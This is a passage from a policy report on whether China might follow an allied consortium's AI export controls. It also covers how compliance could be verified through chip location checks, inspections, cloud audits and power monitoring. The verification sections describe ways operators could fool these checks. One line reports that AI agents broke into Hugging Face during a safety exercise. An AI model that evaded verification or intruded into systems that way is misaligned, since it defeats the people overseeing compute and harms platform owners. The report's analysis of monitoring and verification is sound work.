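An outsider would find much less law to copy on security against theft and tests before release. The January 2025 rule attached security conditions to its controls on weights, but these were withdrawn with the rest of the rule. The January 2026 rule requires Chinese buyers of H200-class chips to describe their physical security and customer screening. Those measures protect chips inside China from unauthorised users but do not protect an American developer's weights. The clearest template for protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND Corporation report that sets out five levels of security, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states.

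The European Union's AI Act has the clearest testing rules for an outsider to copy. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the old American threshold for weights. Llama 3.1 took nearly four times the European threshold. Developers must evaluate such models, including by trying to make them misbehave, even if they publish the weights. Unlike a licensing system, the Act does not require an official to approve the results before release. It applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, so a Chinese developer may already have to follow it for its European business.

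### What China would be regulating

A government would regulate quite different activities depending on which of these controls it copied. The table assumes that the government is China's.

| Control | Clearest allied text | What China would restrict | Main cost to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and chip-making tools | American thresholds of 2023 and 2026 | Its firms' sales abroad | Foreign customers, once it has chips to spare |
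| Remote access | American rule of November 2026 | Computing that its firms rent to foreigners | Part of its cloud business |
| Closed model weights | American rule of January 2025, withdrawn | Transfers of private weights abroad | Little for firms that publish their weights or keep them at home |
| Published weights | EU testing duty; no export control | Publication by its own developers | Foreign users and influence |
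| Security against theft | RAND's five levels | Its developers' handling of their own weights | Money and inconvenience |
| Tests before release | EU AI Act | Release of its own models | Delay |
| Limits on training | Only proposals such as the multinational consortium | Its developers' largest training runs | Its position in AI |

Chips come closest to the missile case. China makes AI chips, and the American entry would cover the better ones. Outside estimates put Huawei's Ascend 910C at roughly 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, a TPP of about 12,800. Beijing could copy the American threshold of 4,800 into its unified control list and require a licence for every export of that chip. As long as Chinese buyers took every chip that Chinese factories could make, China would lose few sales, so the rule would be weak evidence of restraint, much like Estonia's promise to follow the missile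 guidelines when it had hardly any missile business.

The list of countries would be harder to copy. The MTCR Annex describes goods without naming buyers, so a Chinese ministry could copy it almost line by line. But the American chip rules depend on who the buyer is. The arms-embargoed group contains 22 countries, including Russia, Iran, North Korea and China itself. If China copied the rule on remote access literally, Chinese data centres could not serve Chinese companies. Beijing would have to write its own list of risky countries, although its officials have long claimed to treat all countries equally in export control.

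Security against theft is the easiest control to copy because a government gains from it directly. Chinese developers have their own reasons to keep rivals away from unpublished weights. But the consortium would mainly worry about Chinese theft of its members' models, which better security in Chinese laboratories would not prevent. The consortium would need a promise from China not to steal them, and no control list contains such a promise.

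### Supplier then, target now

When the United States asked China to follow the missile rules, it was asking a missile maker not to arm third countries. The 1994 bargain did not restrict the missiles in China's own forces. Pakistan and Iran would go without missiles, and Beijing gave up sales and some influence over both countries.

The Bureau of Industry and Security has said the chip controls are meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make its own. If Beijing copied the thresholds and refused to sell Huawei chips to Iran, it would lose those sales, and the United States would still refuse to sell China its best chips.

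China was a target in the 1990s too, since MTCR members were supposed to refuse by default to sell it large missile systems. But Washington lifted its sanctions from those years when China promised to restrain its exports. The chip controls respond to China's own military and AI industry, so a promise to restrain exports to third countries would not remove the reason for them.

This also makes it harder to reward good behaviour. In the 1990s Washington could offer commercial satellite launches while its missile controls stayed in place. The obvious reward now is access to chips, which would loosen the control that the consortium exists to run. The United States has already sold some of that access, through the 25 per cent fee on H200-class chips, without asking Beijing to restrain its own exports. It is also not certain that Beijing wants the access. According to a note in *Nvidia H200 Chip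 China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026), David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, described China as "rejecting" the H200.

Beijing could also suspect a commercial motive, since many foreign buyers would turn to American chips if China held back its own. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, defended the H200 sales by saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security). In May 2025 his bureau had issued guidance on how a ban on dealing in unlawfully exported goods applies to China's own advanced chips. China had a similar complaint about the MTCR and American fighter sales.

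The contrast is weaker for countries that handle chips but are not the target of the controls. Washington wants Malaysia to stop buyers from passing chips or computing on to China, which is close to what it once asked China to do about Pakistan. Malaysia had not signed the Pax Silica declaration as of mid-2026, but it could gain a good deal by complying, because the United States now requires licences for Malaysia's chip imports and threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. Such countries might be the most willing to follow an allied consortium's controls without joining it.

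China's position could also shift as its industry grows. If it can export more chips, its choices about third countries will matter more, and the past bargains over its missile exports will become more relevant. China already supplies AI models, since its developers publish some of the strongest open-weight ones.

### Weights cannot come back

Export licensing depends on a government being able to stop the next shipment. A buyer of missiles usually needs more parts, fuel and technical help for years, and each delivery gives officials another chance to refuse.

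Governments cannot recall a model's weights after they are published. The 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1, stored at two bytes each, take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Once the developer posts the file, anyone can download, copy and share it, and deleting the original does not affect the copies. Users can also train the model further to remove the limits its developer built in. If a government discovers six months later that the model helps people make a pathogen, it can punish the developer but cannot get the weights back.

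A useful control on published weights has to work before publication, so it would be more a testing rule than an export rule. It would also have to work nearly every time, because a developer that publishes a dangerous model supplies every country at once, including those that the consortium denies chips, while a missile firm that evades its licence supplies one customer.

No American export rule, including the January 2025 rule, has ever restricted the publication of open model weights. A consortium that asked China to stop publishing its strongest models would be asking for more than Washington has asked of its own companies, and Beijing would quickly say so. The members would have to adopt the restriction themselves before an outsider had anything to copy. But a government has a selfish reason to hold back a model that could help someone start an epidemic, because its own population would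 be at risk. China would not be the target of such a rule, and it would not need a reward from Washington to see the reason for it.

### How fast the numbers age

The MTCR's benchmark for large missiles has lasted since 1987 because a missile that can carry a crude nuclear warhead 300 kilometres is no less dangerous when other countries have better missiles. But a chip matters mostly in comparison with the chips that others have. As chips improve, a fixed performance threshold for chips covers more ordinary products every year, and the pressure to raise it grows.

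In October 2023, chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more faced a presumption of denial for export to China. By January 2026, a seller that met certain conditions could get case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000, more than four times the earlier threshold. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, BIS expected thresholds to change when it wrote that rule. It set country limits on chip exports through the end of 2027, one generation behind what it thought the most advanced models would need, and made the threshold for models adjustable.

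Thresholds based on training compute also weaken as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published its V3 model five months after Llama 3.1 and reported that V3 did as well or better on most standard tests. V3 uses only about 37 billion of its weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the same formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of Llama's total. DeepSeek reported the test results itself, and test scores are a rough measure of ability. Even so, a threshold of 10²⁶ that covered models of a given ability one year could miss equally capable models the next.

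An outsider that copied the numbers in the American list would have to update them whenever the Americans did, but China seems to have left its missile list unchanged for thirteen years. If a ministry had adopted the whole American list in February 2025 and never updated it, at the end of 2026 it would still have been requiring licences for private model weights that American companies could export without one.

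## Would China align with such controls from outside?

The case for expecting China to align rests on four premises:

1. Beijing shares the consortium's interest in keeping dangerous AI capabilities away from third parties.
2. The consortium can offer Beijing something it wants.
3. Copying the controls costs Beijing less than joining the consortium or openly opposing it.
4. Beijing can copy them without seeming to submit to Washington.

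Three of these conditions held for missiles. Washington had rewards to offer, China lost few sales by copying the list without the strong presumption of denial, and Beijing could issue the list as Chinese law without endorsing the regime. The shared interest was mostly missing until about 2001, which may be why Beijing published rules but did little to catch the firms that broke them.

The premises are not equally necessary. China issued its first chemical export rules in 1995 without any American reward, apparently because its treaty duties and its own security were reason enough. A strong interest can therefore make up for a weak reward, and vice versa. AI looks like the reverse of the missile case, because Chinese institutions describe some of the same dangers as Western ones, but the best reward the consortium could offer is access to the chips it exists to withhold.

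### What Chinese developers and regulators had promised by 2025

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The only one from mainland China was Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. The companies promised to test their models for severe risks and to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

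That December, China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a body with close ties to the government, published safety commitments from 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek. The commitments overlap with the Seoul text on working practices. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test models by trying to make them misbehave, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about their models. But they did not promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk or to stop if a model crossed one. The missile decree has a similar gap. The companies' omission may be innocent, since most of them trailed the American leaders in 2024 and may have thought such risks remote.

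The government's technical guidance is closer to Western concerns. In September 2024 China's national cybersecurity standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which it revised a year later. The framework warns that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It is guidance, so companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

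Some Chinese researchers have also adopted the missing thresholds. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for managing frontier risks. It uses "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" as early warnings, much as Western companies' frameworks do. The laboratory tested leading models that month and found that none had crossed a red line. The framework shows that Chinese specialists know the Western approach and find it useful, but it does not bind Alibaba or DeepSeek.

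### The draft export list of October 2026

All of these texts concern how developers behave in China. Later, in July 2026, officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). They also discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology.

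On 16 October China's trade ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to a catalogue of those that firms may not export, or may export only with a licence. Their joint Announcement 48 (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026) covers 23 technologies in AI, five in biomedicine and 12 in solar power. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, counts six bans and 17 licence requirements among the AI entries. The ministries took comments until 15 November. Five days later, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described the scope of the controls as unsettled.

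One part of the announcement took effect immediately and requires firms to register before transferring any of the 40 technologies abroad, reporting the recipient, country, intended use and expected price. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the catalogue, and infers that officials want better data before they decide what to license. Firms must also register if a foreign company is about to take control of the technology. ChinaTalk links that clause to Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, and Chinese authorities then had the deal reversed.

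Under the draft, a developer would need a licence to send a large model's core technology abroad if the model meets any one of three tests:

- Its training took 10²⁶ operations or more.
- It has two trillion weights or more.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a public measure such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

Core technology includes the weights, important copies saved during training, the source code, the architecture, and methods for training the model or running it faster.

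The compute test would cover no Chinese model released by late October. ChinaTalk cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, that the largest Chinese training runs took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. But four Chinese models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, already have more than two trillion weights. The two tests give such different results because Chinese developers, who are short of chips, often build models that use only a small part of their weights for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, to judge by its name, has 2.4 trillion weights, with about 95 billion active at a time. At six operations per active weight per token, Alibaba would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, eleven times as many tokens as Meta used for Llama 3.1.

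The rules also depend on how a model goes abroad, according to the trade ministry's answers to reporters, which ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprints in full. If a foreign customer uses a Chinese model over the internet, the developer needs no licence, because the technology stays in China. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's machines counts as an export. A developer that publishes a restricted model's weights would get an automatic licence almost as soon as it applied. Technology that is already public would be exempt.

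The draft would ban exports of AI tools that write malicious code and keep altering it to avoid detection. Its biomedical part would ban exports of certain technologies involving pathogens. The ministry justified the AI entries by warning that "non-state actors" or malicious groups might use such tools to attack infrastructure, defence industries or government systems. This is the clearest official evidence of China's interest in keeping dangerous AI from third parties.

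Other entries have different purposes. Akin describes three more kinds of banned AI export: models trained on the most sensitive class of Chinese data, powerful AI agents for Chinese government and defence systems, and systems for checking whether data crossing China's border is fake. These bans mainly protect Chinese secrets. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), the solar entries are the strictest of all because they offer no exemptions and extend to equipment. The ministry cites the use of solar technology in defence and space, but Chinese companies also lead the world in solar, so China is probably using its strictest terms to protect that lead as well as its security.

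### Did Beijing copy the American threshold?

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations looks borrowed from foreign rules. It matches the American rule on model weights of January 2025 and, as ChinaTalk points out, also appears in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and California's SB 53. The trade ministry told reporters that China had consulted common international practice. Drafters who started from Chinese models would probably have chosen a lower figure, such as the 10²⁵ in the European Union's AI Act, because 10²⁶ does not yet cover any Chinese model.

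The rest of the draft resembles the American rule less closely:

| | American rule of January 2025, since withdrawn | Chinese draft of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute test | More than 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations or more |
| Other tests | None | Two trillion weights, or a place in the world's top ten |
| What it covers | Weights of closed models | Weights, source code, architecture and training methods |
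| Publishing new weights | No licence needed | Automatic licence |
| Favoured countries | Exception for companies from the United States and certain allies | Easier exports among members of a Chinese-led organisation |
| Default answer to an application | Presumption of denial | None announced |

The tests based on size and ranking suit Chinese models and have no American counterpart. The catalogue dates from 2001, and Beijing has used it against Washington before. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Beijing added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business. Akin notes that the catalogue is separate from China's dual-use control system, which now includes the missile list.

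The timing doesn't suggest a bargain like those of the 1990s either. American officials had stopped enforcing their own rule on weights 17 months before this draft appeared, and they formally withdrew the rule a month after. There is no sign that Washington asked for the draft.

Some of the resemblance could have arisen without copying. A government that wants to license only the most capable models needs a measurable criterion, and a developer knows how much compute it used before anyone has tested the model. Any government would also see little point in licensing a file that everyone can already download. Rules that a government reaches independently may last longer than copied ones, because it keeps them for its own reasons and needs no reward. But it also has no reason to change them when the consortium changes its rules.

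### What could the consortium offer?

Chinese policy suggests that access to foreign computing still has some value to Chinese firms. Under the October draft, firms that build and run their own data centres abroad or have their chips manufactured there would receive automatic licences. Officials would be unlikely to make such projects easier if they thought Chinese firms could do without them. November's American rule on rented computing also tightened controls on foundries, the plants that make chips to other companies' designs, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected.

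This reward is probably losing value. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) cites Nvidia's statement that it was effectively shut out of China's data-centre market by the end of its 2026 financial year. Nvidia added that its absence had helped competitors gain customers and developers. In July Huawei showed the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a system that links many chips to train large models. The longer Chinese developers write software for Huawei's chips, the less reason they have to switch back, and the more Chinese chipmakers have to lose if Nvidia returns. The consortium would get less in exchange for chips in 2028 than in 2026, unless Chinese factories fail to keep up.

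In 2026 Washington offered something smaller that left its chip controls unchanged. The two governments had held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. At their summit in September 2026 they agreed to meet regularly to discuss the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the different names they gave the talks. The White House called them the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, and China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

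Both governments had a recent reason to want a warning channel. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says the channel requires each government to first make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments to then agree on how serious an incident has to be before one warns the other. Neither government would have to adopt the other's list.

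US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a wider agenda on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in charge of them, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Washington can share testing methods without giving up any chips, and a Chinese laboratory can use those methods on its own models without anyone's approval. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent also said the two sides should have no illusions about their differences.

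Those differences were plain within days. The Commerce Department issued its rule on rented computing on 16 November, and Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on the 19th. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that the United States opposed global rules on AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). His position makes it harder for China to align from outside, because China can't follow allied safety rules that the United States refuses to write.

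### The cost of restraining open models

China would lose foreign users if Beijing restricted its open models. According to ChinaTalk, publishing weights has won Chinese developers trust and worldwide adoption, at some cost in revenue. Businesses outside China have come to rely on these models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes the uncertainty that the proposed controls create for Indian companies that use models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. A consortium that asked Beijing to stop the publication of strong models would be asking it to give up China's main advantage in foreign markets.

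The automatic licences suggest that Beijing does not want to accept that trade-off now. Thorbecke argues in a newspaper column, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, that Beijing is letting open models flow while making clear that it could stop them. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, leaves open in the newsletter *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* whether the licences will be extra paperwork or a new way to control developers. If officials can refuse or delay an "automatic" licence, they will be able to stop a dangerous model before its developer publishes it, a power that American export officials lack.

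That power would cover more models each year. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with five to ten trillion weights, well above the draft's limit. ChinaTalk observes that the exemption for public technology gives developers a reason to publish their largest models before the final rules take effect. For a few months, the draft rules could therefore speed up the uncontrolled spread they are meant to prevent.

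China would lose much less from testing models before release and better protecting unpublished weights than from limits on whom it may supply, because neither measure takes away foreign customers. The December 2024 commitments also already include testing. For both measures, China would lose less by copying the controls than by opposing the consortium.

### A Chinese-led organisation

In the 1990s Beijing criticised the supplier regimes but had no rival group of its own. It now has one for AI. On 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will be based there. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives WAICO's aims as promoting cooperation and global governance, and making AI beneficial, safe and fair.

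Xi presented WAICO the next day as an answer to the call of the Global South. He also objected to countries stretching the concept of national security in AI and putting their own security above that of others. These objections resemble China's old complaint about the supplier regimes. UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave the complaint some support at the same event, saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

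WAICO's membership is a bigger obstacle to alignment than its speeches. Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela among the founders, and all four are under American arms embargoes. Pakistan, the main customer in the missile disputes, is also a founder. In its October answers, China's trade ministry promised to make technology exports easier among WAICO members when they serve training, technology sharing or joint rule-making. That promise covers Russia, and an allied consortium would try to keep its best AI away from Russia. So even if China copied every threshold on an allied list, it could still disagree with the consortium about who may buy.

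The organisation could also help Beijing align without seeming to submit. If the consortium published good tests for dangerous capabilities, China could propose similar ones through WAICO and present them as the work of many countries. The trade ministry's reference to international practice in October served the same purpose, as did the foreign ministry's vague credit to other countries for the missile rules of 2002. Kazakhstan is both a founder of WAICO and a formal adherent of the MTCR, so a government can belong to a Chinese-led group and follow Western export rules in another field.

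### What analysts expect

Most of the specialists VOA interviewed expect limited cooperation on accidents and no common system of controls. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the incident channel would deal mainly with serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He believes the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to think it can catch up, which makes any cooperation harder. He still thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks.

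Chinese commentators tend to put the burden on Washington. He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the Global Times that the United States must deal with the friction it had caused, including the November chip rule. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), others defended the October draft as a routine update that stops core technologies from leaking out. None of this suggests they see the draft as China's contribution to a shared effort. Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant quoted by The Straits Times, reads it as a signal that Beijing will not stand still just because relations with the West have steadied.

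The most hopeful statements have come from scientists. In March 2024 the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, in a statement in Beijing that proposed red lines for AI, including that no system should help people design weapons of mass destruction. Scientists don't issue export licences, but the Chinese government names the same danger in its AI safety framework.

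These forecasts differ largely because they make different assumptions about whether Chinese leaders fear an AI disaster more than falling behind the United States. If leaders mainly fear a disaster, they have reason to adopt allied tests and stop exports of tools for cyberattacks or biological weapons, even without a reward. If they mainly fear falling behind, they will treat an allied list as part of the effort to hold China back. The evidence from 2026 fits both views. The October draft would ban exports of malicious-code tools, which fits the fear of disaster, and make it harder for American companies to buy Chinese start-ups, which fits the fear of falling behind. Beijing could act on both fears, matching the consortium on malware and pathogens while resisting it over chips and customers.

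## How could a consortium tell real alignment from a copied list?

If Beijing put the American chip thresholds into its unified control list, allied governments would know which exports needed a Chinese licence, but not how officials handled applications or what happened to firms that exported without applying. Li Fangwei went on supplying Iran for years after China published its missile list, so a consortium would need evidence of how the ministry applies the list.

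### Four tests from the missile record

Published refusals would be the most direct evidence, because a presumption of denial takes effect only through officials' decisions. China's trade ministry could publish yearly counts of applications, approvals and refusals for each type of item without naming buyers. The American licensing office published such figures for missile goods in 2001. Low refusal counts would not prove that controls were lax, since firms often don't apply when they expect a refusal. But years of chip exports to Iran or Russia without a single refusal would be hard to reconcile with a presumption of denial.

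Penalties are most convincing as evidence of alignment when they fall on large, well-connected firms, and Beijing did not name any such firms as penalized in the 2000s. Fining an obscure trading company does the government almost no harm, but fining Huawei or suspending part of Alibaba's cloud business would be expensive and embarrassing.

Updates to the control list are the easiest evidence to collect, since anyone can compare the dates of the two published texts. Only updates that tighten controls count for much, because an outsider gives up nothing by relaxing a threshold when the consortium does. Even a prompt tightening shows only that the ministry is keeping track of the foreign rules.

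The best test is cooperation on named cases, which have a deadline and often a visible outcome. China stopped the chemical bound for North Korea in 2003 and let the *Jairan* sail in 2025, and foreign governments learned more from those two results than from any regulation. But the cases have to be well chosen. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes smugglers who import Nvidia chips legally into countries such as Malaysia, relabel them and ship them on to China. To stop that trade, Beijing would have to enforce American controls against its own industry, so a refusal would not be surprising. A Huawei shipment to Iran would be a fairer test of whether China restrains its own exports.

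How much of this evidence a foreign government could see depends on the technology:

| Evidence | AI chips | Cloud access | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused licences | Hidden unless Beijing publishes them | Hidden unless Beijing publishes them | Partly visible if a strong model never comes out, though its developer may have other reasons |
| Penalties on large firms | Visible if Beijing announces them | Visible if Beijing announces them | Visible if Beijing announces them |
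| Updates to the rules | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Action on a named case | Fairly visible, since the chips either arrive or don't | Mostly hidden in the provider's records | Visible for published models, hidden for private transfers |

When a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, the consortium can test the model directly, which was never possible with missiles. Its testers can download the model on the day it appears and try to get help from it with a pathogen or a cyberattack. If Beijing claims that its developers test for these dangers before release, a model that gives such help would contradict the claim. Testing at this stage is too late to stop that model, but it requires no Chinese cooperation and measures how well the Chinese system works.

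### Finding the chips

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate ten methods that American officials could set up within about a year to check on exported chips. They wrote for a government policing its own country's chips, but they think the methods could later be used to monitor international agreements.

One of the two measures they call both new and highly effective is a location check based on delay. Each advanced AI chip carries a unique cryptographic key, so it can prove its identity to a trusted server at a known place. The server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light covers about 200 km of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 km away, because the signal travels both ways. A chip in Shenzhen would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, roughly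 2,600 km away.

A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because congested or roundabout routes also cause delay, and an owner can add delay on purpose. If the checkers set their limits by the speed of ordinary networks, a fast private line can make a distant chip look closer. An attacker who takes over a server can falsify the timings. The method also misses chips in warehouses or in transit, since a chip can reply only when it is installed and connected.

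Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Researchers have demonstrated a rough version on Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. American law may soon require something similar. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the package.

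The other, simpler method is for a government to keep a registry of serial numbers and owners, pick a few chips at random and tell their owners to deliver them to a nearby embassy within 24 to 48 hours. A chip smuggled abroad would probably not arrive in time. Pulling a few chips would barely disturb a data centre, since a study of 1,056 chips found that operators already replaced about 0.45 per cent a year because of faults. Embassy staff would have to watch for replicas and swapped serial numbers.

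Both methods are awkward to apply to a rival's own exports because they raise the question of who controls the system. Huawei, not Nvidia, would have to build the key into its chips, and someone would have to run the servers. If the consortium ran them, it would learn where Huawei's foreign customers keep their computers, but if Beijing ran them, the consortium would again have to trust what Beijing reported.

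### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and match serial numbers against export records. An American criminal case from 2026 suggests how an operator might fool them. Prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald summarise the indictment, the scheme replaced servers that had already gone to China with non-working replicas bearing the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. Inspectors could guard against such tricks by switching the machines on and verifying the identities of the people who show them around.

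Video is cheaper, and Avellar and Grunewald rate it moderately effective. AI-generated video could show a compliant building in place of the real one, so they suggest that the auditor give unpredictable instructions, such as asking staff to hold up a code or open a particular rack.

Even honest inspections can mislead if they cover only declared sites. In the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on visits to declared facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Similarly, a government would pass every inspection if it opened one data centre to inspectors and trained its best models in another.

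Cloud access leaves less to inspect, because the chips stay in place and only the customers change, so auditors would need the provider's records. Avellar and Grunewald propose calculating each customer's computing by multiplying the chips' peak speed by the share of that speed actually used, the running time and the number of chips. By that formula, 10,000 H200s running for 90 days at 40 per cent of peak speed would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. An operator that falsely reported 12 per cent would lower the reported total to about 9 × 10²⁴, below the European Union's threshold for risky models. Billing records wouldn't reveal the false figure, but measurements of power use might. A customer could also split its work between several providers, so the providers would have to compare records.

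The American rule of November 2026 already requires exporters to keep evidence of how a foreign data centre screens its customers, and to treat missing information as a warning sign, according to the National Law Review. Beijing could demand the same evidence from foreign data centres that buy Huawei chips. The consortium could then ask those data centres, many of them in third countries, whether anyone had ever checked how they screen customers.

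### Confirming what a training run did

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two tasks: checking whether declared computing did what its owner claimed, and checking whether the owner has undeclared large-scale computing. Doing one well does not help with the other, and a cheat will exploit whichever check is weaker.

A verifier can check declared work with a method called proof-of-learning. The developer saves snapshots of the weights during training and records which data it used between them. The verifier then picks a stretch at random, repeats that part of the training and checks that it ends close to the next snapshot. This takes only a fraction of the original computing, but the verifier needs the weights, the data and the code, which are the developer's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues therefore want the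 replay to happen on a small computer cluster that both sides can guard, and they list building such clusters among the unsolved problems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates proof-of-learning as still needing research and development.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses part of the trust problem with a method for recording the data going in and out of a cluster without a processor that both sides trust. The records provide raw evidence for a later check, but the method does not determine whether the work broke a rule, and it cannot find an undeclared cluster.

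Another approach is to monitor the electric current a chip draws. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clipped a sensor around a chip's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip idled, trained models and ran finished ones. He fitted a statistical model only to the permitted work, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows containing training, including training disguised in five different ways. When he hid training by alternating bursts of it with permitted work, a continuous monitor caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

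The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at that frequency 1,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day. A worse weakness is that the operator could secretly train a model while the verifier records "permitted" work. The monitor would then learn to treat training as normal and could miss hidden training without raising any alarm, so the verifier has to be sure at the start that the operator is honest.

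Researchers also disagree on how much computing to monitor. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set numerical thresholds. Their ceilings for a training run range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Their thresholds for monitoring range from 16 H100s to 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 1,000 H200s. The lowest monitoring threshold would subject many universities and small firms to inspection. The highest would leave room for the small secret data centres that *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) treats as a likely hiding place.

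| Proposal | State of development in late 2026 | What a rival would have to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Registry and return requests | No registry exists, but the method needs only ordinary shipping and storage | Who owns each chip and where it is |
| Delay-based location checks | Prototype on the H100, with Nvidia's version on the way | Each chip's rough location and a key that outsiders can check |
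| On-site inspection | In use | The chips, layout and suppliers of its data centres |
| Audits of cloud records | Untried in export control | Its providers' customers and how much computing each uses |
| Electrical sensors | Laboratory experiment | Access to power cables and an honest sample of normal work |
| Replay of training | Research | Weights, data and code, at least to a machine both sides trust |
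| Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies | Usable now, with uncertain results | Nothing by choice, except that whistleblowers need protection |

The methods that reveal most about a training run are the least mature and require the most disclosure from a rival. China refused to sign the 2002 missile code largely because it wanted to keep its own missiles secret, so it would probably resist opening its AI laboratories more strongly than it would resist publishing export figures. In the near term, a consortium would mostly depend on intelligence, customs data and court records, as the United States has with missiles.

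### Recognising an outsider

If China, or a country such as Malaysia, passed some of these tests, the consortium would want a way to acknowledge this without rewarding promises before they are kept or giving a rival secrets it could misuse.

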